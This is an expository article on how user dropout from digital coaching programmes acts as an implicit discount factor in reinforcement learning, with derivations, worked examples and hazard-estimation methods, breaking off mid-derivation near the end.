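# Dropout probability as an implicit discount factor in reinforcement-learning coaching

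## Coaching by reinforcement learning when users can leave

Digital coaching programmes are apps and messaging services that prompt people, over weeks or months, to exercise, lose weight, manage an illness or keep up some other habit. Experts often write the rules for who gets a prompt and when. Some programmes instead learn these rules through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, records a numerical reward after each one and shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward over time. The resulting rule, which chooses the coach's action for a user in a given state, is called the coaching policy.

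Many users leave these programmes. A coaching system collects reward only from users who remain, so the more likely a user is to leave, the less weight the rewards they might yield later carry. This has the same effect as a discount factor, a number that designers of learning systems often use to shrink delayed rewards, even when the designer sets no discount. A coaching policy may therefore treat users differently according to how long they are likely to stay.

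### HeartSteps, a coach that learns

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk more. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the learning algorithm for the app's second version, designed for a 90-day trial with people with blood pressure in the stage 1 hypertension range. Each participant wears a Fitbit tracker and chooses five times of day, roughly two and a half hours apart, from the morning commute to after dinner. At each of these decision times, the algorithm either suggests an activity that suits the moment or sends nothing.

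The state is the information available to the algorithm at a decision time. In HeartSteps, it includes the user's location, the temperature, the number of steps in the previous 30 minutes and on the previous day, and how much the user's activity around that hour has varied over the past week. It also includes whether the user is available. If the sensors suggest that the user is driving, the algorithm must send nothing. The action is 1 if the algorithm sends a suggestion and 0 if it does not. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the 30 minutes after the decision time, so a rise from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000. The reward does not include blood pressure, the reason for the trial.

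A policy maps each state to an action or, as in HeartSteps, to a probability for each action. The HeartSteps algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much a suggestion adds to the reward in the current state, and of how uncertain that estimate is. It uses both to compute the probability that the gain is large enough to be worthwhile, and sends a suggestion with that probability. Liao and colleagues keep this probability between 0.1 and 0.8, so the app continues to try both sending and not sending, and researchers can later compare outcomes with and without a suggestion.

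### Return, value and the explicit discount factor

A suggestion at noon may affect more than the half hour after noon. The return is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, and the value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. Designers commonly multiply reward by a number between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. This number is the explicit discount factor, γ, and with it the value of a state s becomes

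V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | the user starts in state s]

where R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ the reward at the second, and E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward matters; with γ at 1 a reward next month matters as much as one now. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, give 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps for which the policy plans. A factor of 0.9 gives ten steps, which in HeartSteps is two days.

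Two days is a short horizon for a 90-day programme. Liao and colleagues arrived at it by treating γ as a tuning parameter. They built simulated participants from the data of the first HeartSteps trial, tried factors of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95, and kept whichever produced the highest undiscounted total reward over 90 simulated days. In all three rounds of the test, this was 0.9. They note that a factor close to 1 tends to make estimates noisy and learning slow. Gazi and colleagues likewise write that a smaller factor steadies the estimates but biases the policy towards short-term outcomes. The explicit discount factor in HeartSteps is thus an aid to learning from scarce data, and reflects neither a preference for earlier steps nor the chance that the user will leave.

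### How "dosage" stands for the delayed cost of messages

Too many messages wear people out. In the first HeartSteps trial, a 42-day study of 37 sedentary adults, Liao and colleagues found that after a run of recent suggestions the next one tended to have a smaller effect, and later rewards were lower too. Their algorithm tracks this with a single number, the dosage, which starts at zero. At every decision time the algorithm multiplies the dosage by 0.95, then adds 1 if the user has received any suggestion since the last decision time, including the separate prompts HeartSteps sends to people who have been sitting. One message's contribution to the dosage therefore halves in a little under three days, and the dosage of a user who got a message at every opportunity would approach 20.

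Every night the algorithm solves a small model of the user's future in which dosage is the only thing that one decision passes on to the next. The solution gives H(x, 1), the expected discounted reward from the next decision time onwards if the app sends a suggestion at dosage x, and H(x, 0), the same quantity if it sends nothing. The difference is the delayed cost of a suggestion:

η(x) = γ[H(x, 0) − H(x, 1)]

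The probability of sending a message is then the probability that the immediate gain exceeds η(x), kept between 0.1 and 0.8. If η were zero, the coach would be a contextual bandit, which maximises only the immediate reward. Liao and colleagues expect such a learner to send too many messages.

The discount factor substantially changes how much a message's effect on later rewards counts. Suppose each unit of dosage lowers every later reward by the same small amount. One message then lowers later rewards by 20 times that amount in total. With γ at 0.9, the discounted total is only about 6 times that amount, because most of the reduction comes late. A lower γ would make the reduction count for even less.

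The evidence that the dosage term works is modest. In simulation, the full algorithm earned more total reward than a bandit for 29 of 37 participants, but the two also modelled the reward differently, so the improvement cannot be credited to the dosage term alone. In the early pilot, seven of eight participants walked more in the half hour after decision times than they had during a first week without suggestions, but the pilot had no comparison group. One of the eight began to respond less to suggestions, and the probability of sending them started to fall only about six days later. Liao and colleagues concluded that the dosage term needed improvement.

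Gazi and colleagues report that the second and third deployments ran a bandit whose reward was the log step count plus an estimate of long-run value, which the team had computed in advance from the first trial. The team has since run a fourth deployment, for adults with obesity, and is preparing a fifth. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) lays the groundwork for a forthcoming HeartSteps trial with randomised least-squares value iteration. This method learns long-run value for each participant, and dropout matters more when a coach plans further ahead.

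### Dropout as a state with no way out

In the dosage model, burden lowers step counts but never makes anyone drop out. Liao and colleagues warn that real users can lose interest quickly, but their simulated participants all stay for the full 450 decision times. Gazi and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which a user reacts to poor delivery by removing the app.

A model of a coach needs one more state to represent dropout, which is a user's departure from the programme. The simplest models treat dropout as permanent, so this state is absorbing, meaning that the user stays in it whatever the coach does. The reward is normally zero at every later step, often because the user's data stop and not because a designer chose that value. The zero does not measure what the user does after leaving, since someone may delete a walking app and keep walking.

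The dropout hazard, h, is the probability that a user who is active in a given week leaves at the end of it. The survival probability is the probability that the user is still active at a given week. To be active in week t a user must have stayed at the end of every earlier week, so

P(active in week t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ₋₁)

and the survival probability for week 1 is 1. The hazard concerns only people who are still there, whereas the survival probability concerns everyone who started. A headache-diary app gives a concrete picture of a hazard, though over a study period and not a week. In *Daily Reminders Increase Adherence to an Electronic Headache Diary (DMKG-App)*, 155 of 3,886 active users (4.0%) made no further entry after an ordinary period. When the app's daily reminders failed, the share was 220 of 4,236 (5.2%).

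### How many people leave

Retention figures depend heavily on how researchers define dropout. *Predictors of long-term resistance exercise adherence* (Conti, Marzagão and colleagues, 2026) followed 389,481 users of Fitbod, a commercial training app, for a year from their first recorded workout. It counted users as dropouts once they had accumulated more than six weeks without an active day between day 29 and day 365. Half of the 100,709 beginners had dropped out by week 19. At week 52, 10.1% of beginners remained, compared with 18.3% of self-described intermediate users and 25.8% of advanced users.

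The figures overstate permanent departure because the missed weeks need not be consecutive, so someone who trained in 41 of the 48 weeks counts as a dropout. But they also leave out people who quit after trying the app once or twice, because Conti and colleagues included only people who had worked out at least once a week for the first 28 days. Fitbod supplied the data and is among the authors' affiliations.

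Research trials often report much better retention. *Factors Influencing Adherence to Digital Lifestyle Interventions for Adolescents* (Boumparis, Studhalter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16.9% of enrolled participants were lost during the intervention, pooled across 108 comparisons. The studies varied so much that this average is a poor guide to any single programme. Trials also often follow up actively with participants, and *Attrition in Digital Self-Management Interventions*, a review of programmes for liver disease, suggests that this partly explains the high retention in those programmes. The Fitbod figures are probably a closer guide for a coach in ordinary use, subject to the reservation about permanence.

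The beginners' curve in the Fitbod data corresponds roughly to a weekly hazard of 7 or 8% from week 11, the earliest anyone could meet the definition, to week 19, and a little under 5% from then to week 52. These rates are averages over people with different risks, and some of the differences can be detected early. In *Machine learning predicts weight change in a real-world digital health application*, Glasbrenner, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of 26,714 users of a 12-week weight-loss app would show some activity in each of the last four weeks. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen user who stayed above one who did not; chance is 0.5. Their best model scored 0.81 using facts known at the start and 0.90 when they added app use in the first month. The first score depended heavily on age,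 which was missing for most users, and fell to 0.64 without it. The second barely changed. A coaching policy whose state includes recent app use therefore has considerable information about who is likely to leave, even if nobody included it for that purpose.

### Two users with different hazards

A numerical example isolates the effect of leaving. Two users follow the same programme, and each produces 1 unit of outcome, such as a completed exercise plan, in every week they are active. The likely stayer has a dropout hazard of 0.02 a week and the likely leaver has a hazard of 0.20. Both hazards are constant, and users who leave never return. In this simplest version, the coach's actions change neither the weekly outcome nor the hazard.

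The calculation also depends on the order of events within each week. Here, the coach acts, the user produces the week's outcome, and then the user leaves with probability h. Both users are therefore certain to produce the first week's unit. If users could leave before producing the outcome, each week's expected outcome would be multiplied by another (1 − h), which would reduce the likely stayer's total by 2% and the likely leaver's by 20%. The survival probabilities below assume that users leave only after producing the week's outcome.

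| Week | Likely stayer (h = 0.02) | Likely leaver (h = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.60 | 0.004 |
| 52 | 0.36 | 0.00001 |

Because an active week yields exactly 1 unit, each entry is also that user's expected outcome for that week, as of the start of the programme.

Suppose the designer trains a coaching policy on the total-outcome objective, the expected undiscounted sum of outcomes over the weeks a user is active. The explicit discount factor is 1 and no term favours either user, so in any week when both are active, a unit of outcome from the likely leaver counts as much as one from the likely stayer. Once coaching can make a difference, does the policy learn to coach them alike?

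## Converting a dropout probability into a discount factor

Whether the policy coaches the two users alike depends on how much their later weeks count in the objective. The total-outcome objective is an expectation, so it weights each week by the probability that the user is still active, rather than equally. When the hazard h is constant, this is exactly equivalent to discounting by a factor of 1 − h per week.

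### The proof for a constant hazard

Let N be the last week in which a user is active. With a constant hazard, the survival probability for week t becomes

P(N ≥ t) = (1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹

Statisticians call a random time of this kind geometric. Let Rₜ be the outcome that the user produces in week t if still active, under some fixed coaching policy. The user's total is R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N, a sum of random length. To give it a fixed length, write 1{N ≥ t} for a switch that equals 1 while the user is active and 0 afterwards:

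total = Σₜ 1{N ≥ t} Rₜ, for t = 1, 2, 3, …

The next step takes the expectation of each term separately. This is always valid for a finite sum. It is also valid for an infinite sum if the terms shrink fast enough, which they do here because if no weekly outcome is larger than M in size, the terms add up to at most M/h.

Each term then splits into two factors:

E[1{N ≥ t} Rₜ] = P(N ≥ t) × E[Rₜ]

This step requires departure to be independent of the user's state and the coach's actions. Under that assumption, the people still active in week t are a fair sample of everyone who started. If people tended to leave after bad weeks, those remaining would be doing better than average, and the split would be wrong. Putting the terms back together gives

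E[R₁ + … + R_N] = Σₜ (1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹ E[Rₜ]

The right-hand side is the discounted value for an imaginary user who never leaves, with 1 − h as the discount factor. The equality holds exactly for every policy, so the two objectives rank all policies in the same order. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) proves that the two objectives share the same best policy in a game between a sender and a receiver of information that ends at a geometrically distributed time.

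*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues, 2024) gives much the same derivation, calls geometric discounting "a coarse model of a finite process lifetime", and uses the derivation to choose γ. If a machine takes one step an hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, then γ^175,200 = 0.7, so γ is about 0.999998 an hour, or 0.9997 a week. The same calculation for the Fitbod beginners, of whom 10.1% remained at week 52, gives a hazard of about 4.4% and an implicit discount of 0.956 a week. The effective horizon is about 56 years for the machine and 23 weeks for the beginners. A single rate fits the beginners only roughly, because they left faster before week 19 than after it.

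### The same result as a Bellman equation

Many learning algorithms work from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows. Dropout adds the absorbing exit state, whose value is zero. An active user in state s moves to another active state s′ with probability 1 − h and to the exit with probability h, so

V(s) = E[R + (1 − h)V(s′) + h × 0]

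where the expectation is over the week's outcome and the next active state. An explicit discount factor multiplies everything after the current week:

V(s) = E[R + γ(1 − h)V(s′)]

The effective discount factor is γ(1 − h), where h is the dropout hazard, and the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)). A γ of 0.8 with no dropout gives the same equation as a γ of 1 with a 20% hazard.

In a learning program, the discount from dropout comes from individual departures. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) lets the discount factor differ for every transition, meaning every combination of state, action and next state. The return multiplies each reward by all the discounts before it, so a single discount of 0 removes all later rewards. White uses this to mark the end of an episode without adding an absorbing state. For a coach, the discount is the designer's chosen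 γ in weeks when the user stays and 0 in the week the user leaves. With γ = 1, the discount averages 0.8 over the likely leaver's active weeks.

In White's taxi simulation, a discount of 0 at the pickup led the taxi to learn a worse route than a discount of 0.1 did. The taxi must collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Each turn incurs a penalty, which doubles once the passenger is aboard. With a discount of 0, the taxi learned to minimise turns on the way to the passenger, then had to make more turns with the passenger aboard, for a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1, which gave a small weight to rewards after the pickup, it approached the passenger from a better direction and scored −7.7.

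### Shapley's stop probabilities

The equivalence goes back to Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), which introduced the first general dynamic model of a game, according to Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015). In this model, two players repeatedly choose actions, one pays the other, and the position changes at random. *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Koucký and colleagues, 2012) explains that Shapley's payoff was the undiscounted sum of rewards. Instead, the probabilities of moving to another position add up to less than 1, and play ends with the remaining probability. Shapley observed that one could equally let play continue forever and multiply the reward at time t by γᵗ.

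Every round has some chance of being the last, so the sum stays finite. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) bounds it by M/s, where M is the largest possible payment and s is the smallest stop probability. The likely stayer's sum equals this bound, 50 units.

The result also applies to a coaching policy, which has no opponent, because the textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* defines Markov decision problems as stochastic games with a single player. The standard statement for this case is Proposition 5.3.1 in Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) report it in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*: for every policy and starting state, the expected total reward up to a geometric stopping time with parameter 1 − γ equals the expected discounted reward with factor γ. They warn that a single γ may be inaccurate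 when termination depends on states or actions. Shapley had already noted that the model could handle such cases, according to *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018). *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each state and action its own probability of continuing.

*Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) describes another version of the stopping game, in which the player receives a single payment, determined by the state in which play stops. A weight-loss coach judged by each user's last recorded weight is scored the same way. The probability that week t is the last is h(1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹, so the expected score still uses the discount weights, now multiplied by h. These weights add up to 1 for each user, so the likely stayer and the likely leaver count equally overall. Their horizons still differ,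 because the first five weeks hold 67% of the likely leaver's discount weight and 10% of the likely stayer's.

### Fifty units against five

In the running example, each active week yields 1 unit, so V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V and the user's value is 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)). With γ = 1, this is 1/h, which is 50 for the likely stayer and 5 for the likely leaver. Because the weekly outcome is 1, these values are also the effective horizons in weeks.

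| Explicit discount factor (γ) | Likely stayer | Likely leaver | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 33.6 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| 0.95 | 14.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.90 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

When γ is 1, dropout is the only discount, and the gap between the two users is at its widest. Lowering γ narrows the gap because it shortens the long horizon much more than the short one. This doesn't help the likely leaver, because the coach plans less far ahead for both users. The gap alone also doesn't mean that the coach favours either user. In this version of the example, no action changes the outcome or the hazard, so every policy earns 50 from one user and 5 from the other.

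The objective is still finite with γ = 1 because everyone eventually leaves. In a task with no end, the undiscounted sum can grow without limit, so designers need a discount or another criterion, such as the average reward per step.

An explicit discount can also change the goal when an episode may end early. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a single reward for completing a task. With γ below 1, an agent may prefer the faster of two strategies that succeed equally often. Setting γ to 1 removes this preference and still gives a finite return. If γ must be lower, the distortion stays below ξ if γ is at least (1 − ξ) to the power 1/H, where H is the maximum number of steps. For a coach rewarded once, when a user reaches a goal within 52 weeks, keeping the distortion below 5 percentage points requires a weekly γ of at least 0.999.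 With a weekly γ of 0.99, the upper bound on the distortion is about 41 points.

The table treats one step as a week, but discount factors apply per step, so factors for steps of different lengths can't be compared directly. HeartSteps makes five decisions a day, with a discount factor of 0.9 per decision. Over the 35 decisions in a week, this compounds to about 0.025, a far steeper discount than a 20% weekly hazard produces. If departures were spread evenly over the week, the likely leaver's hazard would be about 0.6% per decision. The effective horizon would then be 9.5 decisions for the likely leaver and 9.9 for the likely stayer, both close to two days. Dropout therefore makes almost no difference to the horizon of a coach that plans only two days ahead. It becomes important when the designer raises γ so that the coach can learn about effects over weeks or months.

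### Counting dropout twice

Suppose a designer expects 5% of users to leave each week, sets γ to 0.95 to allow for dropout, and then trains the policy on simulated users who also leave at 5% a week. This counts dropout twice. The effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the effective horizon is about 10 weeks instead of 20. Outcomes in week 26 have a weight of 0.08 when it should be 0.28.

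Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, give an identity that explains the error. Let T be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another, γ the true discount factor and γₚ a lower one that the algorithm uses for planning. Then

γₚT = γ[(1 − ε)T + ε × 0], with ε = (γ − γₚ)/γ

The zero is a table of zeros, so a fraction ε of the probability leads to no next state. Planning with a lower discount factor is therefore the same as planning for users who have an extra probability ε of leaving at each step. In the designer's case, the true factor is 1 and the planning factor is 0.95, so ε is 5%. Combined with the simulated departures, this produces a policy suited to users who leave at a rate of 9.75% a week.

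Either allowance for dropout is correct on its own. The designer can simulate departures and set γ to 1, or simulate users who never leave and set γ to 0.95. With a constant hazard, both choices give the same expected value for every policy.

The error is harder to spot when the training data come from real users, because the effect of a departure depends on how the program handles the user's last record. If the program sets the value of everything after that record to zero, the objective already accounts for dropout. If it discards the final transition, or treats the user as temporarily absent and fills in the value of an active state, only γ accounts for dropout. One way to check is to run the training program on artificial users who produce exactly 1 unit a week and have a 5% chance of leaving each week. The learned value at the start should be close to 20. A value near 10 means the program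 has counted dropout twice.

### Equal averages, different records

The equivalence holds for expected return but not for variance. If a likely leaver never left, but their outcomes were multiplied by 0.8 each week, their discounted total would be exactly 5 every time. A real likely leaver produces 5 units on average, but one in five leaves after producing a single unit, and 49% leave before producing a fourth. The standard deviation of the total is √(1 − h)/h, or about 4.5 units for the likely leaver and 49.5 for the likely stayer. A designer who estimated the likely stayer's value by averaging the totals of 100 such users would have a standard error of about 5 units on a true value of 50. A designer who wanted to guarantee most users a minimum amount of progress could not use the discounted total, because it doesn't measure how outcomes are spread.

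Dropout and discounting also produce different amounts of data. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) proves that the state at an independent geometric time has the same distribution as the states weighted by the discount. Constant dropout therefore leaves a mix of early and late weeks that matches the discount weights. But if 1,000 likely leavers start a programme, only about four are still active in week 26. A simulation without dropout would keep all 1,000 and give their week-26 outcomes a small weight. Both methods estimate the same expected value, but the simulation provides far more data on the effect of coaching in week 26.

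Dropout also gives likely stayers more weight in the data. If equal numbers of each type start and the programme runs until everyone has left, likely stayers supply 50 of every 55 recorded weeks, or 91%. A model fitted to the pooled records will mostly reflect how the likely stayers respond to coaching, whatever discount factor the designer chooses.

### Dropout, time preference and estimation error

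A discount factor may represent the chance of dropout, a preference for earlier outcomes, or a precaution against estimation errors. Dewanto and Gallagher treat dropout-like termination and time preference as facts about the problem, and call a discount artificial when it is only part of the solution method. The same number in a program can represent any of the three, but each needs different evidence.

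Time preference means valuing a benefit now more than the same benefit later, even if the later one is certain. Dewanto and Gallagher link time preference to psychology and economics, and note that (1 − γ)/γ can serve as an interest rate. A weekly γ of 0.99 corresponds to interest of about 1% a week, or 69% a year after compounding. At that rate, an exercise plan completed a year from now would count for 59% as much as one completed today. A designer who wanted a rate of 3% a year would need a weekly γ of about 0.9994, so most of the discounting in a coach with γ at 0.99 would need some other justification.

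Guarding against estimation error is a form of regularisation, which means restricting a model so that it does not fit the noise in limited data. Rathnam and colleagues describe work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that planning with a discount factor below the true one often produces a better policy, even when the policy is judged by the true factor. The advantage is larger when data are scarcer. The designers of HeartSteps chose a discount factor of 0.9 for the same reason. Rathnam and colleagues report that low or zero discount factors are common in mobile health.

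They also prove that lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ε) yields the same best policy as keeping γ and replacing a fraction ε of every transition probability with a distribution that is the same for all states and actions. The algorithm therefore plans as if the coach's actions had more similar effects than the data indicate. This can help when the apparent differences are noise, but it also hides real ones.

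The correction also gives the common distribution the same weight everywhere, although it should give it more weight where data are scarce. Rathnam and colleagues interpret the common distribution as a prior, a set of imaginary observations added to the real ones. If these are to make up a fraction ε of the total everywhere, there must be more of them where there are more real ones. With ε at 0.1, an action observed 900 times in some state receives 100 imaginary observations, and one observed nine times receives only one. In a coaching programme, data are scarcest for late weeks and for states typical of people likely to drop out.

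Rathnam and colleagues propose setting the amount of regularisation separately for each state and action. Even a uniform prior of fixed size outperformed a lowered discount factor across the environments they tested. With either method, a designer can protect against noisy estimates without shortening the horizon for every user. Neither method removes the implicit discount, which comes from users dropping out.

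## Estimating dropout risk that varies by person, week and coaching action

The dropout hazard varies between people, as the Fitbod data show, and may change over time. A coach that sends too many messages may also drive people away. When the hazard depends on the user's state and the coach's action, dropout still acts as a discount, but one that changes from week to week and that the coach can influence.

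### A separate discount for each state and action

Let h(s, a) be the probability that a user in state s leaves at the end of a week in which the coach takes action a. The value of taking that action and then following a given policy is

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ(1 − h(s, a))V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state of a user who stays. Applying the equation week after week gives each outcome its own weight:

V(s₁) = E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (1 − h(s₁, a₁)) … (1 − h(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)) Rₜ]

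*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same product, with a stopping probability that depends only on the state. The product must stay inside the expectation, because the same states affect both survival and outcomes.

Suppose the coach can offer the likely leaver a harder plan for one week, after which the plan and the hazard return to normal. The harder plan yields 1.2 units instead of 1, but raises that week's hazard from 20% to 25%. With γ at 1, the usual plan is worth 1 + 0.80 × 5 = 5 units and the harder one is worth 1.2 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.95. A coach with a fixed discount of 0.8 would value the harder plan at 5.2 and choose it.

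Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, apply this equation to AI-Tutor, a system that recommends the next item to learn or review in an online language course. They replace γ with the estimated probability that the learner will continue, given the learner's state and the recommended item. The item matters because difficult material may teach more but make people give up, while familiar material may bore them. The reward counts both learning an item and making the memory of it last longer. On 23 million learning records from 33,700 learners, Zhai and colleagues report higher completion rates, test scores and knowledge coverage than with competing methods. AI-Tutor also has its own reward and its own map of how items relate, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modelling dropout.

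A learning program that sets later value to zero at each recorded departure needs no estimate of h. However, the likely stayer has only a 1-in-50 chance of leaving each week, so the average over users converges slowly. Multiplying the future value by an estimated 1 − h every week removes that noise, but any error in the estimate carries into the value.

### Fitting the hazard to user-weeks

A discrete-time hazard model estimates h(s, a) from a table with one row for each week each user was active. Each row holds the information available to the coach at the start of the week, the action it took, and a label that is 1 if the user left at the end of the week and 0 otherwise. A user who left after week 3 has three rows, with labels 0, 0 and 1.

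Logistic regression turns the features in a row into a probability:

h(s, a) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ)))

The features x might include the week number, recent app use, the dosage of past messages and whether the coach sent a message this week. The program chooses the weights w that make the observed labels most probable. For the user who left after week 3, the probability of the labels is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)h₃. Its logarithm is a sum with one term per row, so ordinary logistic regression software can fit the model.

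Some users are still active when the data end. Statisticians call these users censored because they will leave at a later, unknown date. All their rows have the label 0, and those rows must stay in the table. If 1,000 likely leavers start a programme and the data end after three weeks, 488 will have left and 512 will still be active. The estimated hazard depends heavily on how the designer treats those 512.

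| Treatment of users still active | Rows | Departures | Estimated weekly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them, with label 0 | 2,440 | 488 | 20% |
| Delete them | 904 | 488 | 54% |
| Count them as leaving in week 3 | 2,440 | 1,000 | 41% |

The form of the model also affects the estimated effect of coaching. In a logistic regression, a weight of 0.3 on sending a message multiplies the odds of leaving by 1.35. This raises a hazard of 20% to about 25%, but a hazard of 2% to only 2.7%. The same multiplier applies to every user unless the designer adds terms that let the effect of a message differ between users.

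*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) uses a different formula to simulate candidates who may reapply after falling short of a required score. With b for the gap between a candidate's score and the goal, and q for the number of earlier reapplications, the probability of dropping out is

1 − exp(−(w₁b + w₂q + w₃bq))

The third term makes a large gap more discouraging after repeated failures. The probability of staying through several attempts is the exponential of minus the sum of these terms, so discouragement adds up. The simulation assumes this form, but a coaching team could fit it to its own user-weeks, with distance to the user's goal and number of missed targets as features.

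Estimating how an action affects dropout requires comparing similar users who received different actions. If a coach sends extra messages to people who have stopped opening the app, the messages will seem to cause the departures that follow. Because HeartSteps randomises its messages, a designer could compare how often users leave after similar moments with and without a message.

The hazards must also be calibrated, meaning accurate as probabilities. The area under the ROC curve, which Glasbrenner and colleagues reported, measures only ranking. Doubling every hazard would leave this score unchanged but halve every effective horizon when γ is 1. Small errors matter most for people who are unlikely to leave. Estimating 3% instead of 2% cuts the likely stayer's horizon from 50 weeks to 33, while estimating 21% instead of 20% cuts the likely leaver's horizon only from 5 weeks to 4.8. A designer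 can check calibration by grouping user-weeks by predicted hazard and comparing each group's prediction with the share who left. The test should use people whose data were not used to fit the model.

*AdaGamma* (2026) warns of a shortcut that can arise when a reinforcement-learning algorithm learns the discount along with everything else. The algorithm adjusts its value estimates to match a target, the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If it can also adjust the discount, it may reduce its error by shrinking the discount until the next state hardly counts. *AdaGamma* avoids this by training the discount against returns over several steps, computed with an older, frozen copy of the discount. A coaching team can more simply fit the hazard to recorded departures and keep that model fixed while the policy learns.

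### When silence counts as leaving

The labels require a definition of departure. Zhai and colleagues point out that online learning has no definite final state, since engagement may fade gradually. An uninstall gives a clear date if the operator can see it, but some people stop using the app without uninstalling it, so a hazard based only on uninstalls will be too low.

A rule based on silence catches these people but also counts some who are taking a break. Suppose a user who is still in the programme skips each week with probability 0.3, independently of other weeks. A rule that treats one silent week as departure would wrongly count this user as departed 30% of the time. Requiring four silent weeks in a row reduces this to 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. That error still matters for the likely stayer, because a hazard of 2.8% instead of 2% shortens the effective horizon from 50 weeks to 36.

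A longer rule also delays the labels. With a four-week rule, someone who fell silent two weeks before the end of the data can't yet be labeled as having left or stayed. The designer should end the training rows four weeks early and use the remaining weeks only to determine who had left by that cutoff. The designer should also date each departure to the person's last active week, because dating it to the end of the four silent weeks would add four weeks of apparent activity for everyone who leaves.

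People who return after a long gap are harder to represent, because the model treats departure as permanent. Suppose half of the likely leavers who drop out eventually come back, with the same hazard and the same chance of returning as before. With γ at 1, the value becomes V = 1 + 0.8V + 0.2 × 0.5 × V, which gives 10 units instead of 5. If returns are common, the designer can add states for users who have been silent for one week, two weeks and so on, and estimate the probability of return from each. The coach can then learn whether a message brings someone back, which is impossible if the program closes the record at the first gap.

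### Why pooled retention misleads

Even a correct definition of dropout can produce a misleading retention curve if users differ in how likely they are to leave. Suppose a programme starts with equal numbers of likely stayers and likely leavers. In week 1, 2% of the likely stayers and 20% of the likely leavers leave, so the pooled hazard (the share of all active users who leave in a given week) is 11%. The likely leavers soon make up a smaller share of those who remain.

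| Week | Likely leavers among active users | Pooled hazard | Expected active weeks from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 11% | 27.5 |
| 5 | 31% | 7.5% | 36.2 |
| 11 | 12% | 4.1% | 44.8 |
| 26 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 49.7 |

After ten weeks, the pooled hazard has fallen to about 4.1%, although nobody's own hazard has changed. A manager might mistake this decline for an effect of coaching or a sign that people become more committed over time. The fall in the Fitbod beginners' hazard after week 19 could also come from a changing mix of users. The retention curve alone can't show whether it does, because changes in individuals' hazards can produce the same curve.

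Discounting everyone by a single pooled hazard also gives the wrong horizon for each user. The first week's hazard of 11% gives an effective horizon of nine weeks. Once everyone has left, dividing total departures by total active weeks gives a hazard of 3.6% and a horizon of 27.5 weeks. That is the correct average of the two users' horizons, but it is far from both 5 and 50 weeks.

The falling hazard is still a sound prediction for a coach that can't tell the two users apart. By Bayes' rule, ten weeks of activity raise the probability that someone is a likely stayer from 50% to 88%. The state should therefore include the number of weeks a user has been active. If recent app use or other features distinguish the two users earlier, the state should include those too.

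*Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies a recommender that is given the types of user in its population but not the type of the person it is serving. The user stays for another item after each like and leaves after the first dislike. Each like changes the probabilities the recommender assigns to the user's possible types, and the current probability of a like acts as what Keinan and Ben-Porat call an implicit discount.

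In the example, half of the users like category A with probability 0.95 and category B with probability 0.79, while the other half like them with probabilities 0.10 and 0.81. An unknown user is more likely to like an immediate recommendation from B, and recommending B every time yields 4.01 likes per user on average. The best policy recommends A every time and yields 9.55. Under this policy, the first half give 19 likes each on average, while the second half give 0.11, down from 4.26 under B. The policy maximizes average user welfare, but almost all of that welfare comes from the first half.

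### From a mix of hazards to a hyperbolic curve

When hazards vary continuously across users, the pooled survival curve can have a simple formula. The derivation is easiest in continuous time, where a user with a constant hazard rate λ is still active at time t with probability exp(−λt). A weekly hazard of h corresponds to λ = −ln(1 − h), which is 0.020 for the likely stayer and 0.223 for the likely leaver.

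Suppose λ varies across users according to a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β. This is a flexible distribution over positive numbers, with mean α/β and a density proportional to λ^(α−1) exp(−βλ). The pooled survival curve averages the individual curves:

S(t) = ∫ exp(−λt) p(λ) dλ = (β/(β + t))^α = 1/(1 + t/β)^α

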